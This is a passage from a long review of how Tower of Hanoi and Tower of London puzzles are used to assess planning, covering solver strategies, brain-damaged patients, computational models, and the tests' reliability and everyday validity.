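Simple changes to the test would help show why a patient fails. An examiner could ask patients to say which disk they intend to move, and why, before they touch it. A patient who gives the right answer and then makes the tempting move has a problem with control. The examiner could also write down each subgoal as the patient mentions it and leave the list in view. If forgetting is the cause, the list should remove most of the errors on conflict moves. A patient who still can't say what to do, with the list in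 view and plenty of time, probably can't work out where the moves lead. Talking through the moves may improve performance, so the examiner would need to compare each patient with healthy people who follow the same procedure.

Another approach is to vary one feature of the problems at a time. McKinlay (2008) found that patients with Parkinson's disease did badly on Tower of London problems when the order of the subgoals was unclear, but had no special difficulty when a problem needed a deeper search. A general loss of look-ahead should have caused trouble with the deeper problems. The question is still open, though, because greater search depth did cause some people to fail in Köstering and colleagues' later analysis of patients and healthy adults.

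The most ambitious attempt uses a different game, Four-in-a-Row, in which players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) studied ten patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. Each played 40 games against computer opponents that got stronger or weaker depending on the player's results.

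The researchers then fitted a model of game play to each person's moves. The model scores a position by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches further ahead along the most promising moves. It can also miss a feature on the board. The researchers used the fitted model to calculate how many moves ahead each person planned, how well the person judged positions and how often the person overlooked something relevant.

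The patients with damage to the lower middle region played worse than both other groups. They didn't look as far ahead, and they overlooked more features. Both planning and attention to what was already on the board seem to have failed in these patients, and counting wins alone wouldn't have separated the two. The evidence comes from only ten patients, and the estimate of their planning depth depends on the model being right. Researchers also usually look for tower planning in a different region. In brain scans of healthy people solving the Tower of London, Nitschke and colleagues found the main prefrontal activity higher up and towards the sides.

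Holton and colleagues also gave larger groups of patients a simpler game, in which each choice affects only the next step. They found no differences in behaviour between the groups, but little sign that anyone was planning, including the healthy people. A test can't detect a loss of planning if healthy people complete it without planning. Goel and Grafman made a similar point about the Tower of Hanoi thirty years earlier.

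Patients can also score normally on a tower test and still have trouble with real-world planning. In *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning*, Goel, Gossai and colleagues (2023) asked 56 war veterans with brain injuries to plan trips. The 18 with damage to the very front of the right prefrontal cortex did worse than healthy people, largely because they got caught up in concrete details too early. The patients who had trouble planning trips showed no impairment on a tower test.

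## Do people who solve a tower puzzle all solve it the same way?

Goel and Grafman thought their patients used the same strategy as healthy people, and Miyake and colleagues expected most of their students to use it too. If solvers use different strategies, the same score can depend on different abilities. In a 1975 paper, *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills*, the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described several strategies for the Tower of Hanoi that place very different demands on memory and look-ahead.

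### Simon's strategies on a three-disk tower

In the earlier puzzle, three disks have to move from peg A to peg C. Goal recursion uses the same division that gives the minimum number of moves. The two smaller disks go to B as a tower, the large disk goes to C, and the smaller tower follows it. Moving the smaller tower is a two-disk puzzle, so the solver divides it in the same way. The small disk goes to C first, then the medium disk goes to B, and the small disk goes on top of it. Before the first move, the solver therefore has three goals in mind, each part of the one before: the whole tower to C, the smaller tower to B, and the small disk to C. With ten disks, there are ten goals. But the solver doesn't need to look at the pegs. Welsh and Huizinga (2005), in *Tower of Hanoi disk-transfer task*, report Simon's point that it is enough to know which goals remain.

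A solver who uses the perceptual strategy does rely on looking. Fum and Del Missier, in *Adaptive Selection of Problem Solving Strategies*, describe the simple version, which amounts to this:

1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg.
2. Clear any smaller disks off the top of it.
3. Clear any smaller disks off the goal peg.
4. Move the disk to the goal peg and start again.

In the three-disk puzzle, the solver starts by clearing the two smaller disks off the large one, but this strategy doesn't specify where to put them. If the small disk goes to C and the medium disk to B, the large disk is uncovered, but the small disk blocks its move to C. A solver who puts the small disk back on A covers the large disk again, and may then return the small disk to C when trying to clear the large one. To escape this loop, the solver has to remember that A and C must be clear at the same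 time, and put the small disk on B. If the small disk goes to B at the start and the medium disk to C, the solution takes at least nine moves instead of seven.

With the sophisticated perceptual strategy, the solver considers both pegs together and deals with the largest disk in the way. The large disk has to go to C, and the medium disk is the largest one blocking it. A and C must both be clear of smaller disks, so the medium disk has to go to B. The small disk blocks that move, so it goes to C. After each move, the solver works out again what is in the way. This produces the seven-move solution if the solver chooses the right peg every time. Welsh and Huizinga say that solvers often make an educated guess between two legal moves, because they haven't realised that the smaller disks should form a tower on the spare peg.

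A solver can follow the move pattern without setting any goals. In this pattern, the smallest disk moves round the pegs in one direction on every other move. Allouche and Shallit (2009), in *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata*, credit the rule to Raoul Olive, a nephew of Édouard Lucas. The solver has to remember the direction and whether it is the smallest disk's turn. On the moves in between, the solver also has to check which of the other two pegs has the smaller top disk.

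The solver doesn't even need that glance, because the number of a move, written in binary, determines the move, as Allouche and Shallit explain. If the number ends in no zeros, the smallest disk moves; if it ends in one zero, the second-smallest moves; and if it ends in two, the third-smallest moves. Twelve is 1100 in binary, so the twelfth move involves the third-smallest disk. When a five-disk tower goes from A to C, this disk travels in the order A, C, B. The twelfth move of the puzzle is this disk's second, so it goes from C to B. A solver can calculate this without making, imagining or remembering the previous eleven moves.

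Simon's last strategy was to learn the moves by rote. Goldwater (2010) notes in *Models of Problem Solving* that the strategies differ in how well they extend to more disks. A memorised list extends poorly, because the seven moves for three disks don't solve a four-disk puzzle.

| Strategy | What the solver has to remember | Does the solver need to see the pegs? | Result with a whole tower |
|---|---|---|---|
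| Goal recursion | Unfinished goals, up to one per disk | No | Shortest solution |
| Simple perceptual | The disk to move next, and enough subgoals to avoid loops | Yes | Often too long |
| Sophisticated perceptual | The disk to move next and the disks in its way | Yes | Shortest solution if every choice of peg is right |
| Move pattern | A direction and whose turn it is | On every other move | Shortest solution |
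| Rote learning | Every move | No | Shortest solution, for that puzzle only |

A perfect solution to a whole-tower puzzle is weak evidence of planning, since the solver may just know the move pattern. Irregular start and goal arrangements prevent solvers from relying on that pattern, but they may still know goal recursion. Welsh and Huizinga suggest that knowing it should reduce the need for planning, working memory and inhibition. If so, some of the people with the best scores may plan the least during the test, because they did their planning earlier, when they discovered the strategy.

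The Tower of London has no equivalent of the move pattern, according to Fimbel and colleagues, but solvers can still learn useful routines. Students who described their solutions to the researchers seemed to recognise common subgoals, such as swapping two balls on the same peg, which takes four moves. One participant who had discovered how to do this then quickly spotted later swaps. These were informal observations, but they suggest that a person may plan a sequence on one problem and reuse it on the next.

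### What students knew about their own strategy

Welsh and Huizinga tested whether people who understand goal recursion do better. They gave students 60 four-disk problems that needed between six and fifteen moves, and analysed the results of 81 students. Half the problems ended with a tower and half with the disks spread over the pegs. The students knew the minimum number of moves and had to reach the goal in that number at the first attempt, with no time limit.

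Afterwards, the experimenter set up a fifteen-move problem and asked each student how it should be solved. Two researchers checked the answers for four elements of goal recursion:

| Element | Share of students who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Move the largest disk to its goal first | 80% |
| Move the smaller disks out of the way | 80% |
| Build a small tower on the open peg | 45% |
| Repeat the process until finished | 62% |

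The 35 students who mentioned more elements solved 45.6 problems on average, compared with 39.9 for the other 46. The number of elements correlated moderately with the score (0.45), so differences in stated knowledge accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Many students with little stated knowledge still scored higher than some students with a lot.

Building a small tower on the open peg was the best single predictor and accounted for 17 per cent of the variation. Once the analysis included it, none of the other three elements improved the prediction. The idea of building a small tower also separates goal recursion from the perceptual strategies. A student who knows only that the smaller disks must get out of the way still has to choose a peg for each one. Earlier studies found that errors and pauses were most common just after a large disk reached its goal, when the solver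 has to start building the next small tower.

The experimenter asked about strategy only at the end, so the study can't show that knowledge caused the better scores. Students who solved more problems may have learned more from them. Welsh and Huizinga checked for this by dividing the test into four parts. If students had discovered the strategy gradually, the two groups should have had similar scores at first and different scores later, but the group with more knowledge was already ahead in the first 15 problems. Perhaps that group discovered the strategy very early. Another ability, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, could also have helped them solve the puzzles and describe the strategy.

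A 2002 teaching experiment described by Welsh and Huizinga gives better evidence about cause. Students who had learned a form of the recursive strategy beforehand did significantly better than a control group. But students who had only been given time to explore the puzzle on their own did just as well as those who had been taught, although they could describe less of the strategy.

In a study from the 1980s, amnesic patients improved at the Tower of Hanoi over repeated attempts without remembering that they had done it before. But a 2001 study found that two people with amnesia used conscious strategies, so it is still unclear how much of the learning is unconscious. Either way, an examiner who asks about strategy will miss some of what a person has learned.

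### Strategies that change during the test

A solver may also change strategy from one attempt to the next. In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published a record of one person thinking aloud as she worked on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi for about 90 minutes. VanLehn (1989) went through the record line by line in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*.

She gave up her first attempt after eleven moves, when she realised that her first move was wrong. On her second, she made the opposite first move and solved the puzzle. She then worked through puzzles with one, two, three and four disks before returning to five. Finally, she solved the five-disk puzzle once more at the experimenter's request.

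Anzai and Simon identified four strategies in this record. At first she followed simple rules, such as not moving the same disk twice in a row. Then she began to mention goals for the larger disks. Later she worked backwards from a large disk to the disks in its way, much as in the sophisticated perceptual strategy. By the end she was thinking about whole towers, as in goal recursion, and said that "the top two disks will be moved to B".

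Her moves show almost none of this. Apart from her first move, every move she made was the best one available, and she solved the five-disk puzzle three times with the same sequence of moves. A tester who counted moves would have given her the same score each time, even though she was thinking about the puzzle in a different way.

VanLehn studied a record of one person solving the puzzle and found eleven points at which she stopped briefly to improve her strategy. His model accounted for 96 per cent of the lines in the record. However, this was only one person, and he chose her record partly because she described her thoughts unusually clearly. The instructions had also encouraged her to look for a good procedure, whereas examiners don't usually encourage this.

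Even a detailed record like this one can be interpreted in more than one way. VanLehn notes that several computer models went through some or all of the same changes of strategy while learning in very different ways. *Developing Problem Solving Competence* (Guimberteau, 2003) explains the second attempt differently. In her model, the solver tries to empty the starting peg and avoids covering the disk that has to move next. These simple aims depend on what the solver can see, and they can still lead to the shortest solution. A solver without experience starts to focus on the largest disk only when it stands alone on its peg.

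Psychologists rarely study strategies this closely now. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes the method that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell developed. The researcher works out how the solver sees the problem, traces the solver's path through it, and infers rules that would produce that path. The researcher then runs the rules as a program and compares its behaviour with the person's. Ohlsson argues that the method fell out of use partly because it offered no systematic way to combine results from many people. Fum and Del Missier point out that talking while solving the puzzle can also change how people solve it.

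Fum and Del Missier avoided this problem by comparing people's errors with those of computer models. They asked students to solve eight four-disk problems, each with a shortest solution of fifteen moves. One group had to use as few moves as possible and the other had to finish as quickly as possible. They analysed the results of 31 students.

| | Fewest moves (15 students) | Shortest time (16 students) |
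|---|---|---|
| Moves beyond the minimum | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Time before the first move | 14.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Total time | 100 s | 69 s |

Both groups improved with practice, from an average of about eleven unnecessary moves per problem on the first four problems to about six on the last four. The problems differed, so the students hadn't just memorised a solution.

Fum and Del Missier then ran five models on the same problems. The simple perceptual strategy best matched the students who tried to save moves, and a strategy with limited look-ahead best matched those who tried to save time. In the look-ahead strategy, the solver makes the moves at once if only the two smallest disks are in the way.

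The difference in behaviour between the groups is much firmer evidence than the match with particular strategies. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the instructions must have caused most of the difference in speed and errors. The models had to match only the average number of errors, and several often matched the same problem. In the group that tried to save moves, the average mismatch was 2.9 errors for the perceptual strategy and 3.1 for the other, which is too close to show what those students were doing.

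### Thinking before the first move

Examiners could try to get everyone to plan by telling them to, an approach Phillips (2001) tested in *Mental planning and the Tower of London task*. People told to make a full mental plan spent considerably longer planning than those who weren't, but they didn't solve the problems more efficiently.

A second experiment suggests why. Phillips asked people to identify the intermediate positions in the best solution. Most could do this accurately up to two subgoals ahead, but not three. If a problem has more subgoals than that, a person who tries to plan it all in advance will have to work out the later part along the way. This would also fit Zook's finding that having to remember extra letters did no more harm on long problems than on short ones.

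However, the limit on planning can't be the whole explanation, because people who did make an efficient plan were no better at solving the problem afterwards. Time before the first move is therefore a poor measure of useful planning, at least on this version of the puzzle.

*Understanding Planning Ability Measured by the Tower of London* (Koppenol-Gonzalez, Bouwmeester and Boonstra, 2010) found that more thinking time was associated with better scores. The 188 students were given twelve problems of five to seven moves. A problem ended as soon as a student made a move that ruled out the shortest solution, so students couldn't start with a rough plan and fix it later.

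The researchers used a latent-class analysis, which looks for groups of people whose results follow a similar pattern. It sorted the students by how long they thought before the first move and by how much this time changed with the type of problem. The four groups were:

| Share of students | Average time before the first move | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10 s | 29% |
| 43% | 23 s | 53% |
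| 25% | 41 s | 61% |
| 5% | 110 s | 82% |

The scores of the two middle groups did not differ significantly, although one group thought for almost twice as long as the other. Koppenol-Gonzalez and colleagues say the quicker of the two planned more efficiently. They suggest that the fastest group worked by trial and error, but that group still solved 29 per cent of the problems. Random moves would solve far fewer, so these students must have chosen many of their moves sensibly.

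The division into four groups is uncertain, because one statistical test favoured four and another three, and the slowest group contained only about nine people. The analysis also grouped people by their thinking times and did not observe their strategies. Two students who both think for 23 seconds may be doing different things, and a cautious student may use the same procedure as a quick one but check the result. The groups did not differ significantly on tests of inhibition or spatial memory, so those tests don't help explain what separated them.

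The results don't contradict those of Phillips. She changed how long people planned and found no benefit, whereas Koppenol-Gonzalez and colleagues compared people who chose to think for different lengths of time. Students who plan better may also be more willing to spend time on it. And a complete plan helps more when the first mistake ends the problem.

### Predicting failures without look-ahead

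If a solver can do well without looking ahead, a model that never looks ahead might predict which problems people find hard. *No Plan, Yet Human* (Migacev, Mengers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AICON, a system originally developed to control robots that handle objects.

AICON chooses each move from the present position alone, without generating a series of future positions and comparing them. It calculates which available move would most reduce the difference from the goal. That move may put a bead in its final place, free a place, or remove a bead that blocks another. The calculation can link several such steps, for example when one bead has to move so that a second can make room for a third. The longer the chain, the weaker its influence on the choice. This method resembles Simon's sophisticated perceptual strategy, in which the solver looks for whatever is in the way and then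 for whatever is in the way of that.

The researchers used existing results on 24 Tower of London problems from 155 healthy people, 51 people with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For each group, they ranked the problems by how many people solved them and, separately, by how many extra moves people needed. They compared these rankings with AICON's and with three simpler measures of difficulty. One was the minimum number of moves. The other two counted how many positions a search program examined, working from one end of the problem or from both ends at once.

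The researchers tuned AICON's two adjustable settings using 22 problems and then checked whether it correctly predicted which of the remaining two was harder. They repeated this with 120 different pairs. This makes it less likely that AICON succeeded only because they had tuned it to the answers.

The two-ended search predicted difficulty at least as well as AICON for healthy people, but AICON predicted it better for all three patient groups, most clearly for people with Parkinson's disease. The minimum number of moves was the worst predictor in every group. Migacev and colleagues conclude that people with a reduced capacity to plan rely more on reacting to the present position.

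AICON's advantage was statistically significant only for Parkinson's disease and stroke. The result for mild cognitive impairment came from just 29 people and could be chance. AICON had no clear advantage for healthy people, but that doesn't show that search is the better model. Every measure could distinguish easy problems from hard ones. AICON seemed most useful for pairs of similar difficulty, but no single comparison among those pairs was significant. All the results come from one set of problems, and AICON's predictions were weakest for the hardest problems.

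The result for Parkinson's disease is more persuasive because the researchers had a reason to expect it. An earlier paper had already reported that AICON did badly when subgoals conflicted, and had compared this with the difficulties of Parkinson's patients. But a model can predict which problems people fail without choosing moves the way they do. Patients may instead look ahead but stop too soon, which would also make them do worst on problems that need a long chain of preparatory moves.

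The search programs also model human planning poorly. They examine positions in a fixed order until they find a solution, however many positions that takes. A 2023 study by Zhang, Lipovetzky and Kemp, cited by Migacev and colleagues, compared several planning programs with healthy people on the Tower of London. Programs that adapted how far they looked ahead matched people best, while exhaustive search was a poor match even for people told to plan first. A 2025 follow-up by Zhang and other colleagues found that planning depth varied between people and even more between problems.

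AICON therefore outperformed a kind of planning that healthy people don't seem to use either. A fairer test would compare AICON with a program that looks only one or two moves ahead. If that program predicted the patients' failures equally well, the patients might still be planning, just fewer moves ahead.

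## Are tower scores repeatable, and do they predict planning in ordinary life?

A clinician who tests a patient's planning usually has one score from one session. That score is useful if the patient would get a similar one on another day and if it reveals something about how the patient plans outside the clinic. The older versions of the tower puzzles have a poor record on both points.

### The same children a month later

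In *Individual differences in cognitive planning on the Tower of Hanoi task* (2001), Bishop, Aamodt-Leeper and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi to 238 children aged 7 to 15. Children of the same age got very different scores. To find out whether these differences reflected brain maturity or measurement error, the researchers tested 45 children again after 30 to 40 days. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.5.

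On the usual assumptions, a retest correlation of 0.5 means that about half the variation in scores is error. A child who scores one standard deviation above average the first time will, on average, score only half a standard deviation above it the second time. With 45 children, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.69, but even 0.69 is low for a test used to make decisions about individuals. Bishop and colleagues concluded that it is "not safe" to use the puzzle to judge the health or maturity of a child's brain. They added that published retest figures for the Tower of London in adults were no better.

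Suppose an examiner tests a child before and after a treatment and wants to know whether the child has really improved. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the standard error of the difference between them is:

standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the retest correlation. When *r* is 0.5, this comes to exactly one standard deviation. By the usual 95 per cent criterion, the child's score would have to change by almost two standard deviations before the examiner could rule out measurement error. A child who went from an average score to one better than 84 per cent of children would not meet it. With a retest correlation of 0.8, a change of about 1.2 standard deviations would be enough.

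Repeating the test may itself lower the correlation between sessions, because a puzzle is new only once. The children in this study did no better on average the second time, and Bishop and colleagues took this as a sign that novelty was not the cause. But the average can stay the same while individual scores change. Some children may have found a better strategy between the two sessions while others lost interest. Such uneven changes lower the correlation because it depends on how the children score relative to one another. If every child had improved by the same amount, it would have stayed the same.

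Tyburski, Kerestey and colleagues (2021) tested 20 adults twice, eight weeks apart, on a five-disk Tower of London (*Assessment of Motor Planning and Inhibition Performance in Non-Clinical Sample*). To limit practice effects, they used new problems of the same difficulty in the second session. People spent much less time thinking before their first move in the second session, but their number of extra moves did not change significantly. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the tower scores from the first session correlated significantly with those from the second.

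This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant even before any correction. The study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.5. Still, its result fits with other low figures. For example, the Tower Test in the Delis–Kaplan Executive Function System, a commercial set of tests that many clinicians use, has a retest correlation of about 0.4.

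### Do the two towers agree?

An unreliable test also makes it hard to find out what the test measures, because error weakens its correlation with everything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at no more than about 0.5, the square root of the product of their reliabilities, even if both measure exactly the same ability. If the second test has a reliability of 0.8, the limit rises to 0.63.

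Scores on the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London have correlated to varying degrees across studies, although researchers long assumed that the puzzles were two forms of one test. Humes and colleagues found only a modest correlation in 1997. Sheehan (2015), in *A Tale of Two Towers*, reviews similar comparisons. The lowest correlation was 0.27, so the two scores shared only 7 per cent of their variation. Welsh and two colleagues found 0.37 in 1999 with a 25-problem Tower of London, and a 30-problem version gave 0.60. In 2000, Welsh and other colleagues administered the two puzzles in more similar ways and found 0.66.

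The lower correlations may partly reflect measurement error rather than a difference in the abilities the puzzles measure. If each puzzle had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.37 would correspond to a true one of 0.74, though the actual reliability of those versions may have been higher or lower. Some versions must be more reliable than Bishop's, since two tests with a reliability of 0.5 could reach a correlation of 0.66 only by chance. Error can't explain everything, though, because five extra problems add too little reliability to a test that already has 25 to account for much of the difference between 0.37 and 0.60.

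Bull, Espy and Senn argued in 2004 that the two puzzles are not interchangeable. The Tower of Hanoi restricts moves by disk size, while the Tower of London restricts them by peg height. The researchers gave each puzzle to a separate group of young children, so that practice on one couldn't help with the other, and gave both groups the same tests of executive functions. This design lets researchers examine whether the same abilities predict success on both towers, although the answer depends on how they score each one.

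Sheehan gave both puzzles to 29 preschool children after matching the structure of the problems and the way he administered them. The scores correlated strongly, especially on the more complex problems, and he concluded that matched towers are interchangeable at this age. However, the strength of the correlation depended on whether a child quit or continued to the standard stopping point, and splitting the children this way left even smaller groups to compare. Tower scores also correlated highly with memory for positions, so the two towers may agree because both depend on that memory, whether or not either measures planning well.

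### What the tester decides

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from decisions testers make before the test begins, such as how to score it. Suppose Anna and Ben each solve ten problems. Anna finds the shortest solution to nine of them but makes twelve extra moves on the tenth, while Ben makes one extra move on every problem. Anna does better if the tester counts shortest solutions, with nine to Ben's zero, but Ben does better if the tester counts extra moves, with ten to Anna's twelve.

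Time limits can also affect scores. The Delis–Kaplan Tower Test has nine problems that take 1 to 26 moves each, with time limits of 30 to 240 seconds. Under a strict limit, Owen's medicated Parkinson's patients could fail problems only because they were slow. The test's overall score also combines accuracy with time.

The examiner stops the Delis–Kaplan test after three failures in a row. This saves a struggling patient from frustration, but it assumes that the patient would also have failed the remaining problems. Young children may lose patience and quit before the stopping rule applies, in which case a low score partly measures attention.

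Some testers allow a second attempt at a problem, so a person can learn from a mistake and still get credit. Shallice mainly counted problems that people solved on the first attempt. Koppenol-Gonzalez's students had to stop as soon as they left the shortest path, while in other versions people can keep going and the tester counts their moves. Koppenol-Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that the choice of score was one of the most important influences on Tower of London results, along with the type of problem and the solver's strategy.

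Even moving the puzzle to a screen may change the results. Bishop and colleagues found that their results were similar to those of three other studies of children solving Tower of London problems with the same number of moves. Children in a fourth study, which used an automated version, did much worse. Many computer versions also block illegal moves, which makes the scores cleaner but removes information about rule violations. Riccio and colleagues found in 2004 that rule violations were the only tower score that separated children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from the other children they tested.

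A statistical analysis of the Delis–Kaplan test results of 270 adults aged 18 to 85 suggests that the test's scores do not all measure the same thing. The analysis compared models that explained the results with different latent variables, or factors. A model with three factors (the time before the first move, the number of extra moves, and the number of rule violations) fitted better than a model with one factor or a model that included the overall score.

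The researchers had put in those three kinds of score, so they had not discovered three separate abilities. Their result means that people who start slowly on one problem tend to start slowly on the others, but a slow start is a poor guide to how many moves they will waste. None of the three factors is clearly a measure of planning. A long wait before the first move, for example, may come from planning, caution or confusion.

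Extra moves may not even form a consistent measure. Tyburski and colleagues analysed five-disk problems from 95 young adults and found a separate factor for almost every problem. Someone who solved one problem efficiently was not especially likely to do so on the next. A total of such scores will be unreliable even if the examiner records them carefully.

### One planning ability or several?

Kafer and Hunter (1997) asked whether four tests that psychologists regarded as measures of planning, including the Tower of London, had anything in common. They gave the tests to 130 healthy adults and tried to explain the results with a single latent variable for planning and problem solving, but the model did not fit. Psychologists had chosen these tests largely because they seemed to require planning, which evidently did not guarantee that the tests measured the same thing.

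The four tests might measure different parts of planning, or they might be too unreliable to show what they share. The study can't separate these explanations, but neither would justify using one of the tests as a measure of planning in general.

Seter (2014), in *To Plan or Not to Plan*, found a little more agreement. She used the Delis–Kaplan Tower Test, a set of paper mazes, and the Zoo Map Test, in which people plan a route round a zoo while obeying rules. She scored each test for planning time and accuracy. Tower accuracy grouped with zoo map accuracy, and tower planning time grouped with maze planning time. Maze accuracy and zoo map planning time did not fit clearly into either group. Planning time and accuracy seem to measure different things on these tests.

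### Patients who pass the tests

Clinicians need a good test of planning partly because patients may not notice their own planning problems. Seter cites a 1998 survey in which caregivers of patients with various neurological conditions reported planning problems more often than any of the other 19 symptoms listed, but relatively few of the patients reported them.

Standard tests can miss these problems too. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulties when they had to carry out several fairly simple jobs within 15 to 30 minutes and decide for themselves when to switch. They typically spent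 too long on one job.

Each job was easy, and Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They suggested that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. A tower puzzle rarely requires people to do this, because the unfinished arrangement and the goal are both in view. Three patients are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is among people who pass the standard tests.

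### Problems without a fixed goal

In 1964 Walter Reitman distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. A problem is well-structured if it specifies the starting point, the goal and the permitted actions, as the Tower of Hanoi does. The instruction "design a toy aeroplane" is ill-structured because the designer has to decide how to make the plane and from what material, how large it should be, and whether it has to fly.

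Goel, Grafman and colleagues (1997), in *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions*, argued that planning in ordinary life nearly always involves ill-structured problems. They asked ten patients with prefrontal damage and ten healthy people to help a fictional young couple with their finances. The couple needed to balance their budget now, buy a house within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years, and retire in 35. Participants could see the couple's accounts and ask questions, and the experimenter offered to do all the calculations.

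Participants talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers divided this speech into single statements and classified each one. In structuring statements, participants filled in missing information, for example by deciding whether $350 a month was a lot to spend on food. The rest of the planning consisted of proposing ideas, refining them and working out the details.

| Type of statement | Healthy people | Patients |
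|---|---|---|
| Structuring the problem | 30% | 42% |
| Preliminary ideas | 22% | 26% |
| Refining ideas | 19% | 14% |
| Working out details | 18% | 7% |

The patients spent more effort on understanding the problem and less on finishing a plan. They actively pursued 58 per cent of the goals, while the healthy people pursued nearly all. Only half the patients considered increasing the couple's income, which meant looking beyond the figures in the accounts. One patient wanted to eliminate the cost of housing and mentioned a place that "sells tents cheap".

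From one statement to the next, the two groups added, evaluated and elaborated ideas in similar proportions. Differences appeared only when their work was viewed over minutes. The patients also stopped about 11 minutes sooner on average, although they knew they could have more time. This difference could be due to chance, but the researchers thought the patients sincerely believed their plans were complete. A tower puzzle can't reveal this kind of misjudgement, because everyone can see when the disks match the goal.

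Goel and colleagues concluded that they could explain the results without assuming a planning deficit. They pointed to four problems that other researchers had already found after frontal damage: trouble retrieving knowledge about familiar sequences of events, trouble generalising from particular cases, trouble changing perspective, and poor judgement about whether a plan is good enough.

Whether this rules out a planning deficit depends on what counts as planning. The patient with the tents did not work out where his idea would lead, so he did fail to plan, at least briefly. Judging whether a plan is complete also seems to be part of planning. The four problems may be ways in which planning fails, rather than alternative explanations.

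The study was also too small to establish exactly what went wrong. Some differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the study included no patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. When the researchers divided the patients by intelligence, the more intelligent half put as much effort into structuring the problem as healthy people did. The patients also had not passed the standard tests, averaging 855 points on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 1,323 for the healthy group. The study therefore shows what a tower puzzle leaves out, but not that someone can score normally on one and still fail at financial planning.

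A later case came closer to isolating the problem. In 2000 Goel and Grafman described an experienced architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. They asked him and another architect of similar age and education to redesign a laboratory space. The patient still had his professional knowledge and used it well to analyse the existing space. But he didn't begin a preliminary design until about two-thirds of the way through the session. He produced three unconnected fragments, developed none of them, and never reached the details.

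He knew what a good design required but couldn't use that knowledge to produce one. Tower puzzles don't require this step because the tester has already defined the problem. This is a single case, but it resembles the later result from the war veterans with brain injuries, in which the patients who had trouble planning trips were unimpaired on a tower test.

### Making plans for everyday tasks

If tower tests measure a general ability to plan, their scores should also relate to how healthy people organise ordinary activities. Seter filmed 92 healthy young adults doing a complex set of everyday tasks with rules. They could choose to plan aloud before starting, and 45 did. She also recorded signs of planning during the tasks, such as gathering the materials before beginning a step.

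Planning beforehand made no significant difference to errors or time. People who planned made 11.1 errors on average, compared with 9.9 for those who didn't, and both groups took about 13 minutes. Planners who made more detailed plans or spent longer on them did no better than other planners.

Seter's result suggests that healthy adults can do a familiar activity well by working out the next step as they go. It doesn't show that planning is useless, because people chose whether to plan, and the planners said they did such tasks less often. They may have planned to make up for having less practice, and might have done worse if they hadn't planned.

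Scores on the planning tests were almost unrelated to how people planned the everyday tasks. Only one of the eight correlations Seter calculated was significant. It was 0.25, in the unexpected direction, and people who planned beforehand did slightly worse on the tower and zoo tests. With eight comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so chance could explain this result.

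These eight correlations concern how people planned, so a test could still predict how many mistakes they make. Healthy students also differ much less from one another than patients do, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Several studies that Seter cites found that people with schizophrenia who scored better on planning tests coped better with everyday life. The tests may detect serious impairment, which would be enough for many clinical purposes, even if they reveal little about differences among healthy people. However, a link in a group with widespread cognitive problems could come from attention, memory or general ability as easily as from planning.

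### The improved Tower of London

Because the Tower of London had poor reliability, some researchers built a better version. Kaller, Unterrainer and Stahl (2012), in *Assessing Planning Ability With the Tower of London Task*, presented a structurally balanced set of problems that accounts for search depth and other properties not captured by the minimum number of moves. This set became the basis of the Freiburg version of the test (TOL-F), which Kaller developed further with Lena Köstering and other colleagues.

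TOL-F runs on a computer that blocks illegal moves. It leaves out the easiest problems, which do little to distinguish between adults because nearly all adults solve them. A version with 24 problems, all of at least four moves, has twice as many items as Shallice's original set. Length alone makes a test more reliable, because lucky and unlucky moments tend to cancel out. Doubling a test that has a reliability of 0.5 by adding equally good items should raise its reliability to 0.67, and better items can raise it further.

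Kaller, Köstering and colleagues estimated the reliability of TOL-F in two large samples, 3,770 people aged 40 to 80 in Mainz and 830 people aged 16 to 84 in Vienna. Later researchers regard its internal consistency as sufficiently high, meaning that people who do well on some of its problems tend to do well on the others. Köstering and colleagues also reported better retest reliability than Tyburski and colleagues later found with their five-disk version. Because the samples are large and cover a wide range of ages, a clinician can compare a 70-year-old patient with other people of about 70 instead of with students.

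Testers can create new Tower of London items for a second session by swapping the colours of the balls. *Parallel and identical test–retest reliability of the Tower of London test* (Schyle, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions that differ only in this way. If red and blue trade places in both the start and the goal, the problem looks different but has the same solutions, with the colours exchanged. The three colours can be arranged in six ways, so the original puzzle's 1,296 problems have only 216 distinct structures. The second version is exactly as hard as the first, which is difficult to guarantee with new problems. However, a person who learned a useful routine in the first session can still use it in the second.

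These changes answer much of the criticism about reliability, uneven problems, inconsistent administration and missing norms, so Bishop's warning about the older Tower of Hanoi is a poor argument against TOL-F. Researchers also can't blame weak results in future studies on low reliability, because a more reliable test should correlate more strongly with everyday planning if the two are related.

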